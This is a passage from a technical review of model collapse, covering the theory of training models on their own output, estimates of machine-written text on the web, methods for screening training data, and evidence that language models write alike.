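Dividing an error by *n* divides its square by *n*². The tenth batch adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first. A third option is to discard the old data but have the latest model generate *i* times as many examples in round *i*. This divides the new squared error by *i* rather than by *i*². The three results are

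$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{larger sets}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}$$

The first factor is the error of a model trained only on the original data. With ten inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, this error is 0.1. The next table shows how many times larger it becomes.

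| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger sets | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

The sum of 1/*i* grows without limit, though very slowly, while the sum of 1/*i*² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Accumulating data can therefore never make the error more than 65% larger than it was at the start. Meanwhile, the original data's share of the total shrinks towards zero. After 1,000 rounds, only one example in 1,000 is original.

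Xu and colleagues had shown that faster-growing synthetic sets can keep the error bounded. They also tested sets whose size grows only as the number of rounds raised to the power 1.1. In a simple case like this one, the summed error then levels off at about 10.6 times the original error, much higher than with accumulating data.

In the regression model, generated data never help. A developer who used only the original examples would keep an error of 1 on the table's scale, lower than in any of the chains. The theory also assumes that the true relation is linear, so the model can represent it exactly.

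*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) examines how far the result extends to other models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, as minimising cross-entropy loss does. Under standard assumptions, keeping the old data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, and the amount of data needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the paper constructs models that collapse arbitrarily fast even when the old data is kept. These models are artificial, and each would find the right answer given enough real data.

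### An error that more data cannot remove

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. According to its abstract, even one synthetic example in a thousand can cause collapse, in the sense that larger and larger training sets stop improving performance. The 2024 preprint gave the figure as one in a hundred.

They asked what happens when a fixed share of the training data comes from a source that differs slightly from the truth. Suppose each extra square metre adds £2,000 to the price of a flat in a city, but a model that generates listings has learned £2,100. If 1% of the listings come from the model, a regression on the mixed data will settle at about £2,001. Collecting more listings averages out the random variation in prices but doesn't remove the extra £1.

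In general, the estimate is off by the synthetic share *p* times the difference between the two sources. The extra squared error is therefore

$$\zeta\approx p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where tr Δ adds up the average squared differences between the true weights and those behind the synthetic data. This holds when there are far more examples than inputs, and when the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If *c*² stands for tr Δ, the total error with *n* examples is about

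$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

One example has 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1, a synthetic share of 1% and *c*² = 1, a value the researchers count as very low quality.

| Examples | Error from random noise | Extra error from synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

With 10,000 examples, the synthetic data increase the error by 1%. With 100 million, they make it about 101 times as large as it would be with real data alone. This ratio grows without limit as more data are added, but the error itself keeps falling towards a floor of 0.0001, and nothing in the model breaks down. With one synthetic example per thousand, the floor would be a hundred times lower.

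Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic" unusually broadly, for any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. By this definition, Victorian sermons are synthetic data for a model of modern conversation. The proof also relies on the regression having to use the same weights for all the data. A language model can learn that sermons and text messages continue differently, and it may similarly learn to keep some machine-written text separate from the rest, but not when the two look the same.

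The experiments with language models give only partial support. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, an imitation of TinyStories written by another language model, Mixtral. They had the GPT-2 model write new stories from the same prompts, then trained models on data in which these new stories made up between 0.1% and 100% of the text, with the original stories making up the rest. They report that even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that normally comes with more data. They predicted that, with larger datasets, the improvement would eventually stop. As with TinyStories, neither the original stories nor the new ones were written by people.

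One possible remedy is to regenerate the synthetic data repeatedly, each time with a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. In simulations where half the data was real, five repetitions restored the normal rate of improvement, but the final model was still worse than one trained on the real half alone. The method also requires knowing which examples are real.

### Whether larger models suffer more

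A larger network can reproduce both the true pattern and the synthetic data's mistakes more closely. To separate these effects, Dohmatob and colleagues studied a simplified neural network whose size they could vary. When the synthetic data differed substantially from the real data, larger models generally degraded more.

The theory predicts that this can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly. Making the model bigger past that point can reduce the damage but does not remove it. In a simulation with 500 training examples, 50 of them synthetic, the largest models performed best when the synthetic data were good, and medium-sized models performed best when the synthetic data were poor. Very small models never performed best.

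The researchers also trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters, on synthetic stories alone. The larger models had lower loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but the smaller models had lower loss beyond about 30 billion. This fits the theory, since a model that is large relative to a small dataset is small relative to a big enough one. But the three models differ in size by less than a factor of two, so the result is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

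### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their eight definitions of "model collapse" from a manual review of 28 papers, many of which never explicitly defined the term. The table pairs each definition with a case described above or in the experiments from 2023 and 2024.

| What counts as collapse | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| Average error rises drastically | Replacing TinyStories at a temperature of 0.3 |
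| Average error is at all higher than with real data alone | Regression with 1% synthetic data |
| Average error grows without limit over the rounds | Regression with replaced data |
| Variety shrinks towards nothing | A bell curve fitted again and again to its own samples |
| More data help less than they normally would | Regression with any fixed share of synthetic data |
| Whole groups of examples vanish or blend together | The image model that ended with one kind of face |
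| Rare examples vanish | The accumulating image model that stopped producing glasses |
| Examples appear that the real data would never contain | The late OPT-125m model that wrote about blue-tailed jackrabbits |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the third definition, under which accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues place Dohmatob's work under the first two definitions, though its claim that larger datasets stop helping also fits the fifth. Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's results differ largely because they address different questions.

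The regression formula for accumulating data shows this. After ten rounds, the error is 1.55 times its starting value. If all ten batches had been real, it would have fallen to about a tenth of that value, so the error is about fifteen times what it should be with ten times the original data. The model has therefore collapsed under the fifth definition but not under the third.

The papers also treat the quality of the synthetic data differently. In the accumulating chain, the generated data are wrong only because earlier models learned from limited samples, so a larger original dataset would make all the generated data more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch between synthetic and real data constant while the dataset grows, as if a developer kept adding text from the same old model. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether the models that write the text improve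 as fast as the datasets grow.

The definitions also explain a dispute about the StyleGAN2 experiment, in which the error doubled and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping the real images only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating prevents it. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate, but a doubled error would still be a problem for a developer, even if it rose no further.

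Schaeffer, who also worked on the TinyStories experiments, and his co-authors argue that the drastic forms of collapse are unlikely in practice because developers keep old data, filter new data and train on more of both each time. They expect that average error will neither jump nor grow without limit, but that models will lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much or how quickly. They also think the benefit from additional data may change. They add that the leading companies already hold large collections of human text from before generated text became common. These collections can preserve old words and facts, but they don't cover later events or new slang.

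### How much human text is enough

Several researchers have tried to calculate the minimum amount of human text needed to prevent the decline. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied a model that stores, for each possible context, the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's output, every context eventually has only one possible next token.

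How quickly variety disappears from the text that follows a phrase depends on how often the phrase occurs, not on the size of the whole dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that, with a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing any general collapse. But a phrase may occur only 20 times in all that text. In the simple model, half the variety in what follows such a phrase disappears within about 14 rounds, while what follows common phrases barely changes. A neural network can reduce this loss by learning from similar phrases.

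Seddik and colleagues then gave every round the same *N* real examples of a context and *n* examples from the previous model. They proved an upper limit on how far later models can drift from the first one. To keep this limit small, *n* has to be roughly proportional to the logarithm of *N*, so they concluded that the amount of synthetic data should be exponentially smaller than that of real data.

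That is much stricter than necessary. Each new model is a weighted average of the real examples, which alone would reproduce the first model, and the generated ones. If generated examples make up 1% of the data, at most 1% of the probability can end up on different tokens, however many rounds follow. A slightly longer calculation allows for far more generated text. The drift in each round is at most the generated share, *n*/(*N* + *n*), times the sum of the previous drift and a new sampling error. Over many rounds, these contributions add up to no more than *n*/*N* times the sampling error. With *s* possible tokens, the sampling error averages at most √(*s*/*n*), so that

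$$\text{average drift}\;\le\;\frac{n}{N}\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{sn}}{N}$$

Drift here means the sum of the changes in all the tokens' probabilities. With a million real examples, a million generated ones and 1,000 possible tokens, it is at most about 0.03, so an equal mix of real and generated text would be safe in this case. For a context with only 20 real examples, the formula gives only a weak limit on drift, and the danger is in such rare contexts.

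Seddik and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Another theorem in the paper shows that most of the original variety survives in frequent contexts even when generated examples far outnumber real ones. They also trained small, character-level GPT-2-style models on Shakespeare. Models trained only on generated text drifted further from the first model with each generation, while those also trained on original text remained stable.

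Developers may not be able to train on all the data they have kept, since data can accumulate faster than computing power. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of limited size. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error in this case appears to stabilise, though nobody has proved that it must.

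Seddik and colleagues simulated a similar process with only ten examples per round. When the examples came at random from the original data and the output of all earlier models, only one of 100 chains shrank to a single token within 500 rounds. When they came only from the last few models, every chain eventually lost all its variety, and drawing on a larger number of recent models only delayed this. Old data help here because they preserve alternatives that recent models have lost.

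### One real example in every round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found a case where even a single real example per round is enough to prevent the decline. Their result concerns exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes bell curves, the Poisson distribution for counts, and the Ising model of magnets. A fixed set of averages can summarize such a model. For a Poisson distribution, the mean is enough.

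When each model trains only on the previous model's output, the expected value of each average in the next round equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The average drifts at random until it reaches a value at which the model generates only identical examples, and then it stays there. For instance, in a Poisson model of how many emails arrive per hour, the mean eventually reaches zero. The model then generates only zeros, so no later model can recover.

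Now suppose every round also includes *m* fresh examples from the true source. If *q* is the true distribution and *θ* the model's parameters, the chain settles into a steady pattern of fluctuation in which the probability of each *θ* is

$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

Parameters far from the truth have a large Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, so they are unlikely. The number of generated examples does not appear in the formula. In ordinary statistics, one outside example among a million would make no difference, but here it shifts the parameters slightly toward the truth in every round, and nothing counteracts that shift.

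A model that avoids collapse can still be imprecise, however. In the Poisson case, the formula gives the model's estimate an average equal to the true mean *ϑ₀* and a variance of *ϑ₀*/(2*m*). If ten emails arrive per hour and one real observation enters each round, the estimate keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is no better than averaging two real observations. With 100 real observations per round, the standard deviation falls to about 0.22. After 1,000 rounds the chain has received at least 1,000 real observations, but replacing the data each round discards most of their information.

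One example is even less satisfactory for a vocabulary. Jangjoo and colleagues include a model in which every possible item has its own parameter, which is the same as a list of words and their frequencies. Suppose each round has *M* generated words and *m* from people, with *m* much smaller than *M*. Pick two words from a late round and trace each back through the words it was copied from. In any given round, the chance that both were copied from the same word is about 1/*M*, and the chance that one of them came from a person is about 2*m*/*M*. The second event therefore comes first with a probability of

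$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

With one human word per round, the chance that two random words differ stays at two thirds of its original value. But that measure mostly reflects common words, and almost the whole vocabulary is missing. A formula that the geneticist Warren Ewens published in 1972 for the variety of genes in a population implies that a dataset of a million words would contain at most about 27 different ones at any time.

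Jangjoo and colleagues also studied regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values. It can prevent collapse without any outside data, but the model then drifts towards whatever the regularisation favours, much as a chain of Bayesian learners converges to its prior expectations. It does not always prevent collapse, since one common form still leaves the Poisson model with a mean of zero. The researchers caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, so their theorem does not establish how much human text a language model needs.

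### Several models learning from one another

Text from many companies' models reaches the web, and each company may train on all of it, so real language models do not form a single chain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each data source to each model that learns from it.

In one of the paper's simulated networks, two models learn only from each other in a closed loop, while another receives information from one model through a second. The pair in the loop has nothing to correct it, but the other model benefits from data it did not generate. The simulations show the same contrast in a larger network, where three models form the closed loop. The paper tests the theory on linear and logistic regression, a curved relation between inputs and outputs, and two standard datasets of small images, but not on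 language.

In the regression model used for single chains, adding a second model does not by itself slow the decline. If model A learns only from B's last output and B only from A's, they form two ordinary chains that each alternate between A and B, and the error in each grows exactly as before. If *k* models pool their output and all learn from the pool, their random errors partly cancel, and the error grows *k* times more slowly. Ten models would take 100 rounds to accumulate as much error as one model does in ten. One model would get the same benefit by generating ten times as much text. The benefit of pooling depends on the models making independent mistakes, so companies that train similar networks on much the same web pages would get less of it.

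## Machine-written text on the web and the sameness of model writing, since 2024

In laboratory experiments that trained chains of models, each on the previous one's output, the chains that discarded the original text lost rare words and facts. Developers who train on the web are somewhere between those chains and the ones that kept the original text. They still have the pages they collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but every new crawl mixes human and machine-written pages, with no labels to tell them apart.

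In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Later measurements are lower, ranging from 2.5% to 74%, and both figures come from the same study.

### Counting machine-written pages

Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software, ran its own AI detector on 900,000 new English web pages from April 2025, each from a different domain. The detector estimates how much of each page a model wrote. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, reports that 2.5% of the pages were purely AI, 25.8% were purely human and 71.7% were a mixture. The 74% in the title combines the purely AI and mixed pages, so a page with one machine-written paragraph counts the same as a page written entirely by a model.

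Law also divides the mixed pages into bands. The detector attributed 41% to 70% of the page to AI in 20.5% of cases, and 71% to 99% in 15.5%. The bands add up to less than 71.7%, probably because they leave out pages with only a trace of AI text. If these percentages are shares of all pages, about 18% of new pages were more than 70% machine-written, and 38.5% were more than 40% machine-written. The article gives no error rates, which matter a lot here because one sentence flagged by mistake moves a page from "human" to "mixed".

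Graphite, a marketing agency, sampled 65,000 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use to train models. It counted an article as AI-written only if a detector attributed at least half of it to a model. In November 2024, 50.3% of new articles met this test, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. Before ChatGPT, 5% did, presumably mostly through detector error. Graphite repeated the study in 2026 with three detectors. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% in the second year, but had levelled out since about January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

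Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, instead took the earliest copy of each page saved in the Internet Archive. They ran a detector on the page's longest paragraph and left out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new English sites as written or assisted by AI.

All three studies looked at new pages, but a crawl also contains old ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code. It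 therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages, such as news articles and blog posts, are not typical of the web.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

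| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New in April 2025, English | Any AI text | 74% |
| Law | New in April 2025, English | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| Graphite | New articles in November 2024, English | At least half | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New sites by mid-2025, English | Written or assisted by AI | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in July 2026, English | Significant signs of AI | 10% |
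| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated after ChatGPT's release, English | Significant signs of AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | Written or edited by AI | 33% |

### How detector errors change the total

The two figures for English pages in the summer of 2026, 10% and 33%, are hard to reconcile at first sight. Both teams used Common Crawl and an open detector made by the company Pangram. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. If it flags a share *f* of pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human pages and catches a share *s* of machine-written ones, the true share is

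$$p=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

To measure *a*, the false positive rate, they ran the detector on crawls from before 2022, where almost every flag had to be wrong. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram's commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 of these pages, which supports the assumption that they were human. On labelled English text, the open detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written passages. If it flagged 20% of English-only pages in a new crawl, the true share of machine-written pages would be about 23%.

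The correction is less reliable for languages other than English. The detector caught only 36% of machine-written test passages in those languages, so the correction counts each correctly flagged page as almost three. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages absent from the test sets. If the detector actually catches machine-written pages at twice the rate measured in the tests, the 17% estimate for non-English pages would fall by roughly half.

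Pew did not make this correction. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if it caught 72% of AI-written pages, Pew's estimate would rise from 10% to 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which together with unreadable files made up 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample contained the same share of such pages and the detector flagged none of them, leaving them out would raise the corrected figure to about 22%. Pew also gave the detector the full text of each page, which probably included menus and footers that made AI writing harder to detect. This may explain some of the remaining gap.

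The trends also seem to disagree. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles was level, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. The share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages replace older ones, but the rise should slow. If an archive starts with no machine-written pages, and each year a quarter of it is replaced by new pages, half of them machine-written, the share rises by 12.5 points in the first year, 9.4 in the second and 7.0 in the third. The faster growth must therefore have another source. Graphite counted only articles and lists, so shops and small businesses may be adding other kinds of machine-written pages, and site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI.

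Most of the growth in machine-written pages has been on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by how many other well-linked domains link to them. The two lowest tiers, which include a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, accounted for almost four fifths of the increase since December 2021. The share of machine-written pages was 27.5% in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. It was about 6% on US government and university sites. A developer who prefers well-linked sites would therefore collect a smaller share of machine-written text than the overall figure.

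The totals also combine pages that could affect a future model differently. A dentist who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of her own notes on a rare gum disease adds information about it to the web. A page generated from the prompt "write 800 words about gum disease" can contain only what the model already had. Visokay and colleagues count both as AI text.

### Training on synthetic text by design

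Developers also add synthetic text to their training data on purpose. They usually have a model rewrite existing web pages, for example as explanations or as questions and answers. A guide by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and datasets, describes a 2025 study in which Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. When about 30% of the text was rewritten this way and the rest was ordinary web text, training could reach the same point five to ten times faster, with no signs of degradation.

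Rewriting differs from the chains that declined because every synthetic passage starts from a page the rewriting model did not write. The original pages also stay in the training mixture, as they do when data accumulates. A rewriting model may still drop odd details and unusual phrasing, and faster training is not evidence that it keeps them.

Strict filtering, the alternative to rewriting, can also remove a great deal of human text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain that two popular datasets had improved benchmark scores by discarding 90% of the web text, which left too little for very long training runs. The NVIDIA researchers therefore filtered less strictly and rewrote part of the text. A filter that favours textbook-like pages removes rare styles and subjects from the training data, so a later model may write in a narrow range because of filtering, even without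 recursive training on model output.

By 2026 some researchers were generating synthetic instructions at the scale of pretraining, as in *FineInstructions* (2026). The companies behind the leading chat systems rarely publish what share of their training text is synthetic, so outsiders cannot relate that share to the models' behavior.

### Screening a training set

A developer who wants to avoid machine-written text has to recognise it first. Some people are good at this, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) lists the clues they rely on, including flawless grammar, quotations that sound too formal and a lack of surprises. But nobody can read billions of pages, and counting words typical of machine-written text is a poor substitute for human readers.

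Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had roughly doubled on newly published pages since early 2023, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. But words typical of model writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became slightly less common between late 2025 and early 2026, while the share of machine-written pages kept rising. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that in six languages such words became less common in news writing after 2022, relative to their baselines. Newer models may overuse different words, people may pick up or avoid the old ones, and the mix of newspapers in the archive also changes.

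Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, judge a whole collection of documents instead of single pages. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how steeply the frequency of phrases falls from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Language models tend to agree more about machine-written text. If *f* holds the three measurements, and *μ* and *Σ* are their average and covariance in text from before generative AI, the score is

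$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The score measures how far a collection is from ordinary human text, accounting for how much each measurement normally varies and how much the measurements overlap. It ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the text came from a family of models the researchers had held out. Their first method for setting the alarm threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, so they had to replace it.

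The tests were small, and the synthetic text came directly from a model or from hand-written templates, not from a chain of models. Training on contaminated data did not make the models less accurate, so Myakala and colleagues could not show that removing the contamination helps. They also warn that removing too much throws away good text.

Ordinary quality filters are not designed to detect machine-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, generated by a method much like the n-gram model of Shakespeare. Two crawls from 2025 contained 36 of these pages. The researchers found one of the 36 among 443 million documents in FineWeb, Hugging Face's public training dataset made from Common Crawl. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as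 English with 98.5% confidence. One page is far too little to harm a model, but defective code was a bigger problem. Another tool, Poison Fountain, produces code, and 93.6% of it passed a reproduction of the filters for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing language models, although an audit found defects in about two thirds of the samples. A filter that checks only whether text looks well-formed will also accept a chatbot's fluent article with a false date in it.

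### Rising scores and missing evidence about the tails

The leading models improved as machine-written text spread on the web, whereas they should have declined if that text were making models worse overall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, scored 167. Over nearly the same period, estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that the share of machine-written pages rose from about 2% to 24%.

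The rise in scores rules out a general loss of measured skill, but machine-written web pages could still have done a smaller harm that other improvements outweighed. Developers also used more computing power, filtered their data and trained models with rewards over these years, so the index cannot show how good GPT-6 Astra would have been without those pages. The index also barely measures whether models retain the rare material in the tails of their training data. A model could lose a regional word for a woodlouse, or the minority view in an old dispute about a manuscript, and still score just as well on tests of mathematics and programming.

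Comparing models that differ only in the crawl they learned from would give better evidence. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) compared models trained on separate crawls and found that the most recent crawls gave strong results. An indirect measure of synthetic text had also risen steeply in those crawls. The researchers wondered whether the synthetic text was helping, but considered their test too simple to show it. Their result is some evidence against early harm from synthetic text, although well under a tenth of pages were machine-written at the time. They judged the models on benchmarks, which again leave out most rare material.

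### Evidence that models write alike

Researchers can directly test how varied model writing is by asking models for something with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and had each model answer every request 50 times. To compare two answers, they turned each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. This is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

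When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is weaker evidence of similarity across the industry.

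In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 answers from 25 models formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. The river occurred in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than either the sculptor or the pickpocket. In original data that Jiang and colleagues gave them, the figures were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for weaving.

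Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated an effective number of metaphors, the exponential of the entropy, which can be read in the same way as perplexity:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

The effective number of metaphors was 6.2. However, 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five models. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were still very concentrated. Time was also an unusually favourable example for finding sameness, because it was among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included silence, travel and food.

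Schaeffer and colleagues had a more serious objection to the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had compared pairs of answers to the same request with random pairs of answers to different requests, and the random pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But two people who each write a sentence about time will share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

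Neither study gave the same metaphor task to a large group of people. Writers have long described time as a river, and a thousand people might often choose that metaphor too. Without that comparison, the figures measure how concentrated the models' answers are, but not whether models vary less than people.

Outside these tests, people often combine their own writing with a model's suggestions. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with this help as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the ones written without it. This experiment did have a human baseline, the stories written without help. It also suggests that models could influence future training text in a way detectors would miss, since a person could take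 an idea from a model and write every word of the story themselves.

The evidence from the web as a whole is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were 33% more alike in meaning than other pages, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both values are low because most pairs of pages cover unrelated subjects. Machine-written pages may be more alike only because they cover fewer subjects. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47), but two quantities that both rise over three years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing.

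### What could make models write alike

Both studies of metaphors generally used a temperature of 1, so low temperature, the simplest explanation for repetition, generally doesn't apply. They also set top-p to 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the excluded tokens had a full 10% of the probability at each of 20 positions, 88% of answers drawn without this limit would contain at least one of them. Top-p therefore removes many unusual answers, though often the excluded token would have changed only the wording.

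Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with another setting, min-p, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. They took this as a reason to look for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may fail to increase variety because it also discards unlikely tokens. Changing the prompt did reliably produce more varied answers.

Preference training can make a model much narrower, even when people only slightly favour the familiar answer. In its standard form, it raises the rewards of a model's answers while penalising any departure from the original probabilities. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by a factor that depends on its reward *r*:

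$$p_{\text{after}}(y)\propto p_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one base model compares time to a river in 30% of its answers and another does so in 50%. If the reward for a river answer is 1 point higher than for any other answer and *β* is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a river answer by *e*², or about 7.4. The shares rise to 76% and 88%. Both models now repeat themselves more and are more alike, although neither learned from the other.

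Models may also write alike because companies train them on much the same web pages. If the writers of those pages prefer river metaphors, every model that imitates them will too. The effect would be stronger if newer models had also learned the metaphor from pages that older models wrote. Some developers train one model directly on another's answers, which could spread a phrase quickly without the web. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes of the similarity between models, but leave testing them to future work.

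Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would separate several of these causes. The table shows the expected result if only one cause applied.

| Cause | Base model, temperature 1 and no cut-off | Post-trained model, same settings |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature or cut-offs | As varied as people | As varied as people |
| Preference training | As varied as people | Less varied |
| Habits shared by human writers | As varied as people, who favour the same answers | About the same |
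| Machine-written training text | Less varied than people | About the same |

A base model given only a request may respond with another request, so researchers would need to give it context, such as the start of a page of metaphors by different students. For a fair comparison, people would need the same task and examples.

The models can still produce other metaphors when the prompt is changed, which is some evidence that post-training is a cause. This does not rule out recursion, because the image model that accumulated generated faces could also reconstruct a pair of glasses when shown one, even though it had almost stopped producing glasses by itself.

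### A test for recursion

Narrow answers from a base model would still not prove that machine-written training text was the cause. Filtering might have removed unusual writing, or the model might have been too small to learn it. To test this, researchers could train identical base models from scratch on different versions of one recent crawl. One would keep the machine-written pages, and another would replace them with human-written pages of the same length on the same subjects.

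The test text should be human writing from before 2022, and the researchers should report the loss separately for common and rare words, phrases and facts. If machine-written text is eroding the tails of the distribution, the model trained on it should have a higher loss on rare material, even if its average loss is the same or lower. The harm should also grow with the share of machine-written text in the training data.

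This would show harm from synthetic text, which could occur after a single generation. Harm from recursion would also have to build up over successive generations. To measure that, researchers could train a third model on pages written by models trained only on human text, and a fourth on pages written by models that had themselves been trained on machine-written pages. The prompts, sampling settings and size of the generating models would have to match. If the fourth model lost more rare material than the third, recursion would be the likely cause.

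Such an experiment is difficult on real web pages because imperfect detectors would leave more than a quarter of the machine-written English pages in the "human" version. The effect may also still be small. If a new model's training text is 24% machine-written, and the models that wrote that part were trained on text that was 11% machine-written (roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply for January 2025), only about 2.6% of the new model's words would have passed through two models. This calculation uses the simple model in which every word is copied from an earlier text.

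## Training on generated answers that have been checked, since 2025

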